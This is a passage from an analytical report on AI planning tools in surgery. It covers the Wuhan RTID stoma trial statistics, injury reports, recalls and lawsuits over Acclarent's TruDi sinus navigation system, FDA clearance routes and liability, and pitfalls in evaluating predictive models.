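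EMJ also reports rates of "necessary" and "unnecessary" stomas. The percentages fit if a stoma counts as necessary when the patient had a leak, and they then imply these counts:

| | RTID (382 patients) | Surgeon's discretion (368 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Stoma, leak | 5 | 1 |
| Stoma, no leak | 66 | 148 |
| No stoma, leak | 4 | 9 |
| No stoma, no leak | 307 | 210 |

Every percentage in the summary matches the counts. In the RTID group, for example, 5 of the 9 patients with a leak had a stoma (55.6%), as did 66 of the 373 without a leak (17.7%).

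The RTID group had 78 fewer stomas, a large and clear reduction of about one for every five patients. Some of those patients would otherwise have kept their stoma for a long time. In *Impact of a diverting ileostomy in total mesorectal excision with primary anastomosis*, 18.7% of patients who received an ileostomy at the first operation had a stoma a year later, compared with 9.9% of those who did not. The 9.9% includes patients who needed a stoma later because of a leak. If the first stoma caused the whole difference, avoiding 78 of them would mean about seven fewer people with a stoma after a year.

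The result on leaks is much less certain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in leak rate runs from 2.6 percentage points lower with RTID to 1.9 points higher. At the upper end, leaks would be about 70% more common than with the surgeon's discretion. EMJ reports that the trial was too small to test non-inferiority on leaks, although the registry entry lists them as one of two primary outcomes. With leaks this rare, ruling out an increase of more than one percentage point would take about 4,100 patients in each group.

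Leaks were also rare by international standards, and the registry entry specifies only 30 days of follow-up. Late leaks are common, and Rutegård and colleagues note that a stoma may delay a leak rather than prevent it. If so, the short follow-up would favor the control group, which had more stomas.

### What four patients can show

With RTID, 5 of 71 stomas (7%) went to patients who had a leak, compared with 1 of 149 (0.7%) without it. This apparent tenfold improvement in choosing patients reflects a difference of four people.

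Among patients who leaked, 5 of 9 in the RTID group had a stoma, compared with 1 of 10 in the other group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a P value of 0.057, the same as EMJ reports. A surgeon overruling the model for just one patient could have changed this result. The P value would have been 0.02 if one more of the nine RTID patients who leaked had received a stoma, and 0.14 if one fewer had.

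Those four extra stomas may still have mattered if they were in the right patients. Applying the Dutch reoperation rates to the leaks in each group gives about five reoperations with RTID and eight without. These numbers are small compared with 78 stomas, and the rates come from other hospitals, but they show that leaks can cause different amounts of harm in two groups with the same leak rate.

A stoma that prevents a leak is also counted as "unnecessary", because the patient has no leak. This may have happened in the control group. Surgeons there gave stomas to 40.5% of patients, so if they had chosen at random and stomas prevented nothing, about four of the ten leaks would have been in patients with a stoma, but only one was. A result that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Experienced surgeons are unlikely to choose worse than at random, so some of their 148 "unnecessary"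 stomas may have prevented leaks.

### The 122 patients left out

The analysis left out 122 of the 872 patients (14%), and EMJ gives no reasons. The usual safeguard is to analyse all patients in their assigned groups, whatever happened next, because those who drop out may differ from those who stay.

If randomisation put 436 patients in each group, 54 are missing from the RTID group and 68 from the control group. These missing patients can't fully explain the fall in stoma use. Even if all 54 had received a stoma and none of the 68 had, the rates would be 28.7% with RTID and 34.2% without.

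The leak result is far more fragile because the whole analysis included only 19 leaks. Two leaks among the 54 and none among the 68 would be enough to give the RTID group the worse result.

The reasons for exclusion also matter, because some could depend on the group. The registry entry excludes patients if the surgeon performs a Hartmann's operation, which closes off the rectum and brings the end of the colon out as a stoma, with no join. If the rule forbids an ileostomy for a patient whose join the surgeon expects to fail, the surgeon might choose a Hartmann's operation instead, and the analysis would then omit both a high-risk patient and a stoma. Nothing in the summary suggests that this happened, but a breakdown of the exclusions by group and reason would show whether it did.

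The trial's planned size also changed. DataLookout's *Artificial Intelligence Assists Surgeons' Decision Making*, which tracks changes to registry entries, shows that the target was first 872 patients and was then cut to 616, and that the trial finally enrolled 872. Changing a trial's size can bias it if the researchers have already seen results, and the record includes no reason for the changes. But the difference in stoma use is too large for such bias to explain.

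### Better choices or just fewer stomas?

RTID reduced the number of stomas and changed who received them. If the hospital had given stomas to the same share of patients, 18.6%, but chosen them at random, about 18.6% of patients without a leak would have had a stoma. With RTID, the figure was 17.7%. So almost all of the fall in "unnecessary" stomas, from 41.3% to 17.7%, came from making fewer stomas rather than from choosing patients better.

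Only the patients who leaked provide evidence about the model's ranking. Nine patients in RTID's group leaked, and five of them had a stoma. Random assignment would have given stomas to one or two of the nine. A result like this would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time, so it is reasonable evidence that the stomas went to patients at higher risk. It doesn't show that machine learning was needed to find those patients, since surgeons could also have picked some of the five by breaking the rule.

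A short checklist might do as well. The Swedish score gives one point each for male sex, obesity and radiotherapy. Its AUC was a modest 0.64 in the data used to build it and 0.66 in patients whose charts the researchers had reviewed, but the team's larger models, with up to ten inputs, performed about the same. The team built them only from patients who had a stoma, partly because the great majority did, so they predict the risk of a leak despite a stoma.

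More elaborate models do not reliably beat simple ones. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict complications after abdominal surgery, describes a study at four Swiss centres in which a machine-learning model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.60 in external validation, while that of logistic regression fell from 0.69 to 0.61. A model built on 9,120 bowel operations did better, falling from 0.89 to 0.78, so large datasets may help. The RTID trial took place at one hospital, so its result can't show how well the model would work elsewhere.

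The most direct test would compare two groups with the same number of stomas, with the model choosing who gets one in the first group and surgeons or a checklist choosing in the second. The trial would have to be large. If 56% of patients with a leak had a stoma in the model group and 30% in the checklist group, detecting that difference reliably would take about 53 leaks per group, or some 2,100 patients per group at the leak rate in Wuhan.

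### Selecting patients without machine learning

Hospitals have been making fewer stomas for years without using a model, with mixed results. Snijders and colleagues compared the 18 Dutch hospitals that made the fewest stomas, after adjusting for patient mix, with the 18 that made the most. The low-stoma hospitals gave stomas to 26% of patients and the high-stoma hospitals to 88%, yet about 7% of patients in both groups had severe leaks. Deaths were more common in the high-stoma hospitals (2.9% against 1.0%). The researchers suggest that the low-stoma hospitals were better at identifying high-risk patients, but the figures could also mean that stomas made little difference to severe leaks.

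Later Dutch data are more worrying. Ingwersen and colleagues found that stoma use fell from 69.8% of patients in 2011 to 29.7% in 2020, while leaks rose from 9.1% to 14.1%. Fewer stomas probably explain part of the rise. Over the whole period, leaks occurred in 7.9% of patients with a stoma and 13.0% of those without. If those two rates had stayed constant, the fall in stoma use would account for about two percentage points of the five-point rise. The other three could reflect better detection, or surgeons leaving out stomas in riskier patients as omitting them became more common. Either way, it would be rash to assume that a hospital can halve its stoma rate without causing more leaks, especially if its leak rate is several times Wuhan's.

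A small study can easily miss an increase in leaks. In *An Institutional Shift from Routine to Selective Diversion of Low Anastomosis*, Duhoky, Piozzi and colleagues (2024) report that stoma use at a British hospital fell from 90% to 72.6% after the unit became more selective, while leaks rose from 11.8% to 17.8%. They conclude that selective use does not lead to more leaks, because the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 205 patients, a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer leaks to 16 points more.

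How a hospital manages leaks may matter as much as which patients it selects for a stoma. *Highly selective diversion with proactive leakage management after low anterior resection* (Talboom, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that gave only 9% of patients a stoma at the first operation and managed leaks actively. Of 99 patients, 75 never had a stoma. Of the 94 who were alive with complete follow-up after a year, 86 had a working bowel join. The study had no comparison group.

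Randomised trials of simpler rules are now under way. The French trial GRECCAR 17 compares giving every patient a stoma with deciding by each patient's predicted risk, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial Evaluating the Tailored Versus the Systematic Use of Defunctioning Stoma* lists it as enrolling. *REsults of LOw Anterior Resections With or Without Preventive Stoma* (2026) describes a non-inferiority trial in low-risk patients, whose main outcome is leaks within 30 days.

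SELSA plans to randomise 212 patients who score 0 or 1 on the Swedish checklist, assigning half to have no stoma. Some of these patients may be at higher risk than intended. Among patients with one point, the national registry recorded leaks in 5.4%, but researchers who reviewed charts at 11 hospitals found them in 17.7%, well above the trial's 10% limit. SELSA's main measure is the share of patients who are alive after two years with neither a stoma nor severe bowel problems, so it will include lasting harm from both stomas and leaks, unlike a 30-day leak rate.

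## Sinus surgery navigation: injury reports and legal responsibility

In 2021 the American company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The new software also works out a path for the instrument to follow. Randomised trials tested the stoma rule in Wuhan and the stent plans in P4, but much of the public evidence on TruDi's safety comes from injury reports, recall notices and lawsuits, which are harder to interpret than trial results.

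The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones around the nose. If drugs don't relieve long-lasting inflammation there, a surgeon can go in through the nostrils with a thin camera and widen the sinus openings so that they drain. In a sinuplasty, the surgeon widens the openings by inflating a small balloon.

Some sinus walls are very thin. The roof of the sinuses is part of the floor of the skull, and a hole in it can let the fluid around the brain leak out through the nose. The deepest sinus, the sphenoid, lies close to the optic nerves and between the two carotid arteries, which supply the brain. The bone over each artery is often less than a millimetre thick, and in some people part of it is missing. Bleeding, or scarring from earlier surgery, can hide the landmarks surgeons rely on, so they use navigation to check their position.

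### How the screen shows the instrument

The FDA clearance document for version 3 of TruDi, which Innolitics reproduces, describes how the system works. The surgical team loads a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation, then uses a probe to match points on the patient's face to the same points on the scan, a step called registration. A pad generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The software uses this current to calculate the tip's position, which it shows as an icon on the scan and updates ten times a second. A tracker fixed to the forehead corrects for head movement.

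Registration relies on the face, but the surgeon may be working several centimetres behind it. If the software tilts the scan by 1.5 degrees relative to the head, a point 70 mm further back will be about 1.8 mm out of place, even if the match at the face looks perfect.

TruDi's specification is a root-mean-square error of 2 mm (the square root of the average squared error), so individual errors can be larger. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a system that only just met the specification would be more than 2 mm off about 39% of the time and more than 3 mm off about 8% of the time. The company's tests found a smaller error of 1.2 mm in a simulated operation, but that is still more than the thickness of the bone over many carotid arteries.

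### An error in the path and an error in the position

Acclarent (2021) announced two new features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, and the system warns the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest path between two points that the surgeon picks, excluding paths that cross bone. This path is not necessarily the safest, since it could run right beside the bone that covers an artery.

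The software might label a thin plate of bone as air and draw a path through it. The surgeon has a good chance of noticing this error, because the plate may be visible on the scan underneath the path.

Suppose the labels and path are correct, but the icon is 3 mm behind the real tip. If the surgeon follows the path exactly on the screen, the instrument goes 3 mm too deep. To detect this error, the surgeon has to compare the screen with the patient, for example by touching a known landmark and checking that the icon touches it too. Studying the scan more closely won't help, because the scan and the plan are both correct. TruSeg's warnings can fail if either the labels or the tip's displayed position is wrong, because they depend on both.

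Magnetic tracking calculated the tip's position before 2021 and still does. As Acclarent describes them, TruSeg and TruPath do not calculate it. Machine learning could have contributed to a wrong position if the update that introduced it also disturbed other parts of the software. But if a surgeon reports that the icon was in the wrong place, the first things to check are the sensor, its calibration, the registration and the tracking.

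### Eight reports before the addition, at least 100 after it

In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi and other medical devices that use AI, in an article Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In TruDi's first three years or so, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The injuries included a leak of fluid from around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

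Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, rather than a bad path.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

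Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 24 a year (100 in a little over four years), a ninefold increase. But nobody has published the number of operations that used TruDi, and a product's use often grows in its first years on the market. If, hypothetically, surgeons used it in 3,000 operations a year at first and 27,000 later, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed.

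Other factors can raise the count. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Recalls can also prompt reports, and Acclarent's September 2023 notice to TruDi customers asked them to report any problems. Lawsuits and news coverage may make surgeons and patients more likely to connect an injury with the device. Lawyers now look for such patients directly. Morgan & Morgan's *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery*, a page from a personal-injury law firm, suggests to patients with complications that a defective TruDi system could be responsible. But many incidents are never reported, so the true number of injuries could be higher than ten.

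A higher rate per operation still wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Acclarent also sold new instruments and changed other software in these years, and surgeons may have taken on harder operations. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may include AI faults that nobody recognised, but a report about a device that contains AI is often about something other than the AI.

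To investigate an injury properly, someone would need to know which software version was running, whether the surgeon had TruSeg or TruPath switched on, how good the registration was, and what the screen showed just before the injury. The FDA says its reports often lack detail and cannot be used alone to place blame.

### Five recalls over the displayed position

Recall notices are more specific about what went wrong. At least five recalls of TruDi equipment concerned the accuracy of the display, one of them before the equipment used AI. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020), Acclarent began recalling three lots of an angled suction instrument in March 2019 because the display showed the tip pointing the wrong way.

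In November 2021, six weeks after launching TruSeg and TruPath, the company recalled 1,543 suction instruments with faulty calibration. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery and optic nerve among the possible harms "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) describes a similar calibration fault in 265 more instruments in July 2024.

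The latest of the five recalls began in October 2025. Integra found that the system might not meet its accuracy specification when hospitals used certain versions of an adapter and the patient tracker together, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025). RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists 1,198 adapters.

Those four recalls involved hardware and its calibration, but the September 2023 recall involved software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units running version 2.3.1 with certain curettes (scraping instruments). The tip of the curette was not where the screen showed it, and FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change". Acclarent told hospitals to stop using these curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

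This is the most relevant recall for the case against the AI, because it shows that changing TruDi's software could put the icon in the wrong place. But the recall record doesn't specify what the change was or whether it involved machine learning. Other sinus navigation products have also been recalled, including a system sold by Stryker (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Scopis ENT Software*, 2024). We can't tell whether TruDi's safety record is unusually bad without knowing how often surgeons use each system.

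### The two lawsuits

The same surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, performed a sinuplasty on both stroke patients. Erin Ralph had hers in June 2022. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising page. Donna Fernihough had her sinuplasty in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that a carotid artery burst during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day.

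Tuoi Tre News reports that Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were ongoing in February 2026. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The surgeon's lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

One surgeon performed both operations, which is consistent with a fault in the system, a problem with the hospital's equipment or set-up, or a problem with the surgeon's technique. Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, of which at least $135,000 related to TruDi. These payments could affect how a court weighs his account, but it isn't clear in which direction, since he had reasons as a consultant to defend the product and as the surgeon to blame it.

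Fernihough's suit makes more detailed claims about the AI, alleging that the surgeon warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. A court order keeps the evidence for this confidential. Even if the figure is right, its meaning depends on what the company was measuring. An 80% overlap between the software's outline of an eye and an expert's might be good enough for a rough warning, but a path finder that crossed bone in 20% of patients would be dangerous. A court could not determine from either figure how far the icon was from the real tip.

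The recalls described above don't obviously explain the two strokes either. They covered suction instruments, curettes and an adapter, while the lawsuits describe balloon procedures. However, a surgeon may use several instruments in one operation.

The one published ruling, from June 2024, was about legal procedure. Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to make a representative of Acclarent answer questions under oath, to find out whether she had a claim. She listed three possible causes: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly its AI. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court overturned the order because Ralph had not shown why she needed the testimony before filing a suit (Walker 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*).

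The ruling therefore left open whether TruDi was defective, but it shows how hard it is for a patient to find out. Ralph already had a statement from the surgeon, whose records, according to her lawyer, showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". She also had testimony from the monitoring company that everything seemed to be working. Neither could explain what the navigation software had done. When the court ruled, she had two weeks left to sue Acclarent, so she had to decide whether to sue before seeing the company's documents.

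### Clearance by likeness

The FDA does not usually require a trial in patients before a device like TruDi goes on sale. Under the main route, known as 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Version 2 of TruDi, cleared in January 2020, had two predicates, an earlier Acclarent system and one from the German company Fiagon. Version 2 was then the predicate for version 3 in 2023.

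The FDA cleared version 3 four weeks after receiving the application. The company had compared the system's positions with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software and run through a simulated operation. It submitted no clinical data. The summary gives figures for how accurately the system locates the tip but none for how often TruSeg's labels or TruPath's paths are right. It does not mention machine learning, although it lists a 3D view of the path to a target among the new features.

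Comparing each version with the one before can let performance slip gradually. The documents that Innolitics reproduces list errors in simulated use of 0.63 mm for the earlier Acclarent system, 1.1 mm for version 2 and 1.2 mm for version 3, nearly twice the first figure. All three were within the 2 mm specification and better than Fiagon's 1.79 mm. Version 2 was also for a wider range of operations than the earlier system, so the tests may not have been equally hard. Still, the company could describe each change as raising no new questions about safety.

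It isn't clear how TruSeg and TruPath got to market. FDA rules let a manufacturer update a cleared device without a new application if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer makes that judgement first. The 2023 recall record lists software version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance, which is older than both features. This suggests Acclarent may have added them under the existing clearance. In the Texas case, the company's lawyer offered a sworn statement on whether the FDA had approved the AI.

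Low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate can take another route, called de novo. The FDA then decides what evidence and safeguards that type of device needs, and later products can use the device as a predicate. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, describes a recent example, the TESSA system for keyhole joint surgery. It uses AI to build a 3D model from a patient's scan and overlays the model on live video. TESSA and TruDi both use a scan and AI to guide instruments, but the FDA treated TESSA as a new type of device and TruDi as a version of an old one.

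In a letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters reports is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the FDA's process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies".

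That is a reasonable concern, but the 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. It amounts to about 78 early recalls, and with an average of three recalls per device, a few products could account for many of them. AI devices also tend to be new. A product on sale for 18 months can't have had a recall in its fifth year, so early recalls will make up more of the total. A recall of equipment for an AI device also need not involve the AI, as with TruDi's wrongly calibrated suction instruments.

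The FDA has also lost some of the staff who could examine such questions. According to Tuoi Tre News, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

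More rules may follow. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the FDA published the draft in September 2026 and planned a two-day public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote functions. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) says guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. TruDi tracks instruments the surgeon holds, so guidance for robots may not apply to it.

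### Who may be liable

A surgeon is liable for malpractice if they fall below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and this harms the patient. Following a computed plan is not a defence in itself. If TruPath drew a line through visible bone and the surgeon followed it, a court would ask whether a competent surgeon would have noticed the problem. A surgeon who rejects a plan that would have avoided the injury is liable only if the patient shows that rejecting it was unreasonable given what the surgeon knew at the time.

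The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. A suction instrument that leaves the factory with the wrong calibration has a manufacturing defect. If every copy of a program shows the instrument's tip in the wrong place, the program has a design defect. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

Manufacturers often stress that the surgeon makes the decisions. In its 2021 announcement, Acclarent specified that TruDi is for use "by or under the direction of a physician" and warned that inaccurate navigation could injure the eyes or nervous system. Such statements help the company because, in most US states, a manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor rather than the patient. But surgeons would not learn from a general warning about inaccurate navigation that a certain curette will appear in the wrong place.

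The argument that the surgeon decides is also much stronger for the path than for the position. A surgeon can look at a proposed path and reject it, but can reject a wrong position only if there is reason to doubt the icon or if a routine check against a landmark would expose the error. A case like Ralph's may therefore depend largely on whether the surgeon made such a check and what it showed.

Several companies may share responsibility, and each could blame another. Acclarent argues in court that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The 2020 clearance document partly supports this, since it lists Biosense Webster, then another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. But Johnson & Johnson (2018) announced that Acclarent had developed TruDi "in collaboration with Biosense Webster". Acclarent's role in development could be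 important because Texas law generally protects sellers that did not make the product, with an exception for those that helped design it. Ralph's lawyers also wanted to know who had supplied the AI. A hospital could also be liable, for instance if it ignored a recall notice and kept using the affected software.

Ralph's lawyer worried that federal law might block her claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most such claims against devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process, which is for the riskiest products. The Court's earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left many claims open against devices cleared because they are similar to one already on the market, since the FDA has not judged their safety in the same way. TruDi was cleared by this easier route, so its makers have less protection in court than makers of fully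 approved devices.

In the public record of the TruDi cases, no jury has decided how these principles apply to surgeons who use AI plans, but experiments give some idea of how jurors might react. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

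In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants considered a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI program had detected the bleeding, compared with 56% if no AI had been used. Neither experiment involved surgery or a jury that deliberated together, but they suggest that a saved computed plan could become evidence against a surgeon who departed from it. That risk gives surgeons a reason to record why they departed from a plan, but it could also push them to follow plans they doubt.

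### Legal duties of oversight

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so it excludes TruDi and most of the planning programs that work from scans. A model like the one in Wuhan might qualify if it used only a patient's records, but its makers would have to explain each prediction well enough for a surgeon to assess it, which is hard with a support vector machine.

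The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight more directly. It treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, and most surgical planning software needs one. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that by up to a year.

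The right to disregard a plan will do little for a surgeon when the screen shows the instrument 3 mm from its true position. The manufacturer's duty to help people notice malfunctions is more useful here. The system might prompt the surgeon to check a landmark before the instrument enters the sphenoid sinus, or show the estimated error as a circle around the tip. If that circle overlapped the carotid artery, the surgeon would know that the instrument might be touching it.

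## What the cases show about testing a planning system

The public record contains no figures for how often TruDi's proposed paths are right. Researchers have tested the other six kinds of system on patients or their records, but what they compared the plans with varied widely.

| Procedure and main test | What the system proposes | What it learned from | Comparator | Endpoint | Adherence recorded? |
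|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract surgery: formula comparisons | Lens power | Past eyes with known results, often combined with optics | Other formulas on the same eyes | Refraction within 0.5 D of the prediction | Not needed, since each formula predicts the result of the lens implanted |
| Hip and knee replacement: planning studies | Implant sizes, angles and cuts | Labelled scans and surgeons' past plans | Flat X-rays or the manufacturer's default plan | Match with the surgeon's choice | Sometimes, as in the Fujian hip series |
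| Left atrial appendage closure: PREDICT-LAA | Simulated fits for several sizes and depths | Mostly mechanics, with AI to label the scan | CT planning without simulation | Leak or clot on a scan at 90 days | Not reported |
| Coronary stents: P4 | Simulated results of stents the operator tries | Mostly flow physics | Ultrasound during the procedure | Heart death, heart attack or repeat procedure within a year | Not in the published summaries |
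| Atrial fibrillation: TAILORED-AF | Areas to burn | 275,020 labelled signals | Vein isolation alone | Freedom from fibrillation at 12 months | Not in the main report |
| Rectal cancer surgery: RTID | Stoma or no stoma | Records of past patients | Surgeon's discretion | Stoma use, and leaks within 30 days | The rule required it, but breaches were not reported |
| Sinus surgery: TruDi's clearance tests | A path for the instrument | Not disclosed | Positions from an accurate robot | Error in the displayed position | No patients involved |

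Apart from the lens comparisons, none of these tests combined a comparison group, an outcome that patients would notice, and a published count of how often operators followed the plan.

### A predicted outcome is not the effect of a choice

Let X be what the records show about a patient, A the surgeon's choice and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a leak and Y = 0 for no leak. A model trained on past operations estimates

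E[Y | X, A = a]

This is the average outcome among past patients with records X for whom surgeons chose a. A surgeon deciding what to do needs a different quantity:

E[Y(a) | X]

Here Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have if the surgeon chose a, whatever the surgeon would otherwise have done. The expression is therefore the average outcome patients with records X would have if they all received a.

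The two are equal if, among patients with the same records, some received each option and surgeons' choices were unrelated to the patients' risk. Random assignment achieves this, but ordinary practice usually doesn't, because a good surgeon acts on information that isn't in the record.

In an invented group of 400 rectal cancer patients with identical records, half have a poor blood supply to the join in the bowel. The surgeon can see this during the operation, but nobody records it. A stoma halves every patient's risk of a leak.

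| Blood supply | Patients | Leak risk without a stoma | Leak risk with a stoma | Patients given a stoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 200 | 40% | 20% | 180 |
| Good | 200 | 10% | 5% | 20 |

Of the 200 patients with a stoma, 37 (36 + 1) have a leak, or 18.5%. Of the 200 without one, 26 (8 + 18) do, or 13%. A model trained on these records would predict that patients like these have fewer leaks without a stoma. In fact, 25% would have a leak if none of them had a stoma, and 12.5% would if all of them did.

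Now suppose the hospital makes no stoma when the predicted risk of a leak without one is below 15%. The model predicts 13% for all 400 patients, so none of them gets a stoma, and 100 have a leak instead of 63. The model underestimated the risk because surgeons had been using stomas to protect the patients in most danger.

Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem, because the 13% is correct for past patients without a stoma. Data from a second hospital whose surgeons also look at the blood supply would confirm it. Adding blood supply to the records would fix the problem in this example, but a developer can't know that nothing else is missing.

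The seven systems differ in how exposed they are to this problem. For cataracts, surgeons can use optics to estimate how another lens would have performed in the same eye. A stent simulation is also meant to estimate the effect of a choice, because the software changes the stent and recalculates the flow, although the result depends on assumed resistances. RTID's model learned from patients whose surgeons had already decided who needed protection, so it could have this problem. The Wuhan trial was still a fair test of the rule, because randomising patients to the rule or to the surgeon's discretion measures the rule's effect even if the model's predictions are not causal. However, the trial had too few leaks to be conclusive.

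The same confusion can affect the decision to operate at all. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a frail patient with a newly found cancer of the digestive tract. A model may correctly predict a high risk of complications within 30 days of surgery, but it contains no information about the patient's outlook without surgery. If that outlook is poor, the patient could still be better off having the operation.

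### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can keep ranking patients well after a hospital starts using it, even while it harms them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre uses a model to predict survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

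Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom survive six months with or without radiotherapy. It has another 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours don't get radiotherapy and 20 more of them die. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival now differs more. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was improving.

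Conversely, a model can score worse because it helps patients. Suppose a hospital that made no stomas began giving them to patients whom a model flagged as high-risk. If the stomas prevented leaks in some of those patients, the model's AUC would fall, and the hospital might withdraw it.

Checking calibration would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survive. A model that saved lives would also make its own predictions wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfectly stable calibration is a bad sign in a model meant to guide treatment.

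Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Surgeons usually treated some patients and not others, as in the stoma example, which makes a rise or fall in AUC harder to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' practical advice, which applies in either case, is to randomly choose which clinicians can use the model, then compare patient outcomes between those with and without it. They also point out that American and European regulators' guidance focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would not have revealed the extra deaths.

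### What agreement with experts can show

Comparing a computed plan with an expert's is much cheaper than a trial. Das, Siva and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Artificial Intelligence-Based and Expert Consensus Implant Planning*, made this comparison for dental implants, the screws that anchor artificial teeth in the jawbone. Two experienced specialists planned 50 implants from CT scans and settled any differences by discussion. A commercial program, Planmeca Romexis, then planned the same implants without anyone correcting it.

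The program chose the same category as the experts for 84% of positions, 86% of lengths, 88% of angles and 90% of diameters. But the categories were so broad that angles of 11 and 19 degrees counted as agreement, because both fell between 10 and 20. The program matched the experts' exact angle in only 24% of cases and came within 5 degrees in 82%. About 95% of its angles should fall between 6.7 degrees below the experts' and 8.1 degrees above. Pivoting a 10 mm implant at its top by 8 degrees moves the tip by 1.4 mm, which could matter near the nerve in the lower jaw.

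A patient also needs all four measurements to be right. The program's plans were outside the study's tolerances for length in three cases, diameter in five, position in six and angle in nine. Das and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 plans were acceptable on every measurement, but the number must be between 27 and 41, depending on how many of those cases overlap. They also give the patients' ages as 42 to 60 with a mean of 26, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

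The dental implant researchers warn that agreement with experts does not show surgical accuracy, and nobody compared the plans with implants in patients' mouths. A program that shared the experts' bad habits would still score well, as would the planners that learned from knee surgeons' edits if they had picked up the surgeons' bad habits.

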